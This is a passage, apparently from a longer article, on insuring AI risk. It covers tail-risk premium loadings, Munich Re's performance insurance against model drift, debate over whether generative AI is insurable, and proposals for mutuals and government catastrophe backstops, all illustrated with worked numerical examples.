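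Even accurate prices didn't make the simulated insurer safe. Xu and colleagues added a charge based on the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. With a heavy charge, premiums were sufficient 79.8% of the time, up from 4.5%, but fewer customers bought cover. The running example shows why such a charge can deter buyers. If a single policy has a 2% chance of a $200,000 claim, the worst 5% of outcomes average $80,000. Adding 30% of that would raise a $4,000 pure premium to $28,000.

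*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) simulated how insurance might affect the wider economy, using a language model to make decisions for 300 companies. With insurance available, 84% of the companies had adopted AI by the end, compared with 75% without it, and an average of 1.3 went bankrupt, compared with 4.3. AI agents performed real tasks in a closed test environment, but rules converted their mistakes into dollar losses, and the researchers ran the comparison only three times. The benefits of insurance could look very different if those rules made losses ten times too large or too small.

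### Insuring measured performance

Munich Re's aiSure avoids some of these problems by insuring how well a system performs. The insurer and the policyholder agree on a measure, such as accuracy, and a minimum level. The policy pays if the system falls below that level, even if nobody sues, so the insurer doesn't need to estimate how many errors lead to legal claims.

Suppose the developer of a tool that reads mortgage applications promises a lender an error rate of no more than 3%. The lender checks 1,000 random applications a month, and an insurer pays $1,000 for each error beyond the first 30. If the true error rate is 2%, the insurer pays about $30 a month on average. If the rate rises to 4%, the insurer pays about $10,100. If there is a 5% chance in any given month that the rate has risen to 4%, the pure premium, or expected payout, is about $530 a month. If the chance is 10%, the pure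 premium is about $1,040.

Almost all of the price therefore covers the risk that the tool gets worse. Conformal prediction can give a valid bound on next month's errors if they are exchangeable with those of earlier months, but the policy pays mostly when they aren't. The insurer still has to estimate how often models deteriorate. It can learn this faster than it could from lawsuits, because each insured tool produces a new measurement every month. Leung and colleagues note that Munich Re has insured against this "model drift" since 2018, so it may have several years of private data.

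Performance insurance is less suitable for liability with a long tail. A medical tool could stay above its agreed accuracy all year and still make one error that kills a patient. The cost of that error depends on the patient and the court, which an accuracy score doesn't measure. Zhu therefore treats performance warranties as one layer of cover alongside product and professional liability insurance.

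### Whether generative AI is insurable

In 1982 the Swiss Re actuary Baruch Berliner listed nine criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. Five are actuarial, such as whether losses occur at random and how large they can be. Two concern premiums and limits, and two concern law and public policy. CSIS reports that in the Geneva Association's assessment, generative AI passed one criterion, had difficulty with five and failed three, all actuarial. CSIS names two of the three as the maximum possible loss and the information gap between insurers and policyholders, but gives the third as loss frequency in one place and average loss in another.

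The Geneva Association calls its own ratings subjective and open to interpretation. It considers older, narrower AI more insurable because such systems do a defined task with more predictable errors. An insurer can address some failures through the contract, by capping its loss on each policy and using tests to see how the policyholder's system behaves. Neither measure fully solves shared failures, since one that affects 1,000 policies with a $1 million limit each could still cost the insurer $1 billion.

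In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict that worries about insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing policies already cover much AI liability without mentioning it, and they expect affirmative cover to grow as cyber insurance did. They also argue for considering each type of liability separately, so that doubts about one don't delay cover for the others. An insurer may be able to price cover for injuries caused by delivery robots long before it can price cover for defamation by chatbots.

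The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the Geneva Association also thinks insurers can cover generative AI with new products and better models. The products already on sale support Abraham and Sharkey's prediction that a market will develop, but silent cover is less reliable now that regulators have approved so many exclusions. A growing market also doesn't show that insurers know the expected loss. While they find out, they can sell cover with a low limit and a large loading for uncertainty, as long as enough customers will pay it.

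Trout and colleagues think that large companies could buy billions of dollars of affirmative cover by 2030 if insurers cooperate on testing, standards and data. Specialist limits are still $50 million or less, so to reach even $1 billion, insurers would have to raise them at least twentyfold in about four years or combine many policies.

### Mutuals and public backstops

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes an insurer owned by the frontier AI companies to cover losses beyond the private market's capacity. Because its members would pay for one another's failures, they would have a reason to enforce safety standards, review incidents together and share safety research. Dattani works for AIUC, which would probably benefit from a larger AI insurance market.

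A mutual with only a few AI developers as members would spread losses without making them predictable. Suppose five developers each have a one-in-100 chance per year of causing a $10 billion loss. The mutual would need to collect $500 million a year to cover expected losses. At that rate, it would take 20 years to save enough to cover one such loss, and the chance of at least one in that time is about 63%. The mutual would therefore need outside capital or the right to demand more money from members after a disaster. American nuclear operators already accept an obligation to make such payments.

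Trout and colleagues also suggest catastrophe bonds and government backstops for extreme losses. They warn that a disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion if it caused a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover, as they did for terrorism after the September 11, 2001 attacks.

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop like the one it created for terrorism insurance in 2002. Insurers would pay up to a set amount, and the government would reinsure certified catastrophic losses above that amount. In the running example, a shared failure costs the insurer about $60 million once every fifty years. If the government paid everything above $20 million, the pure premium would fall from $5,120 to about $4,320 per policy, and the standard deviation would fall from $7,970 to about $2,600. The government would take on the other $800 of expected cost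 per policy and would have to charge for it or leave it to taxpayers.

Deciding when the backstop applies would be harder for AI losses than for nuclear accidents. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors at known sites, under one regulator. A faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses in different industries, and officials would have to decide which losses came from the same event.

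*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the government require insurers to price hypothetical AI disasters, as it already does for terrorist attacks. If every insurer had to price the same scenario, such as a faulty update to a widely used model, regulators could see how far their estimates differed and which insurers would struggle to pay. The estimates would still be judgments, and close agreement might mean only that the insurers had bought the same risk model.
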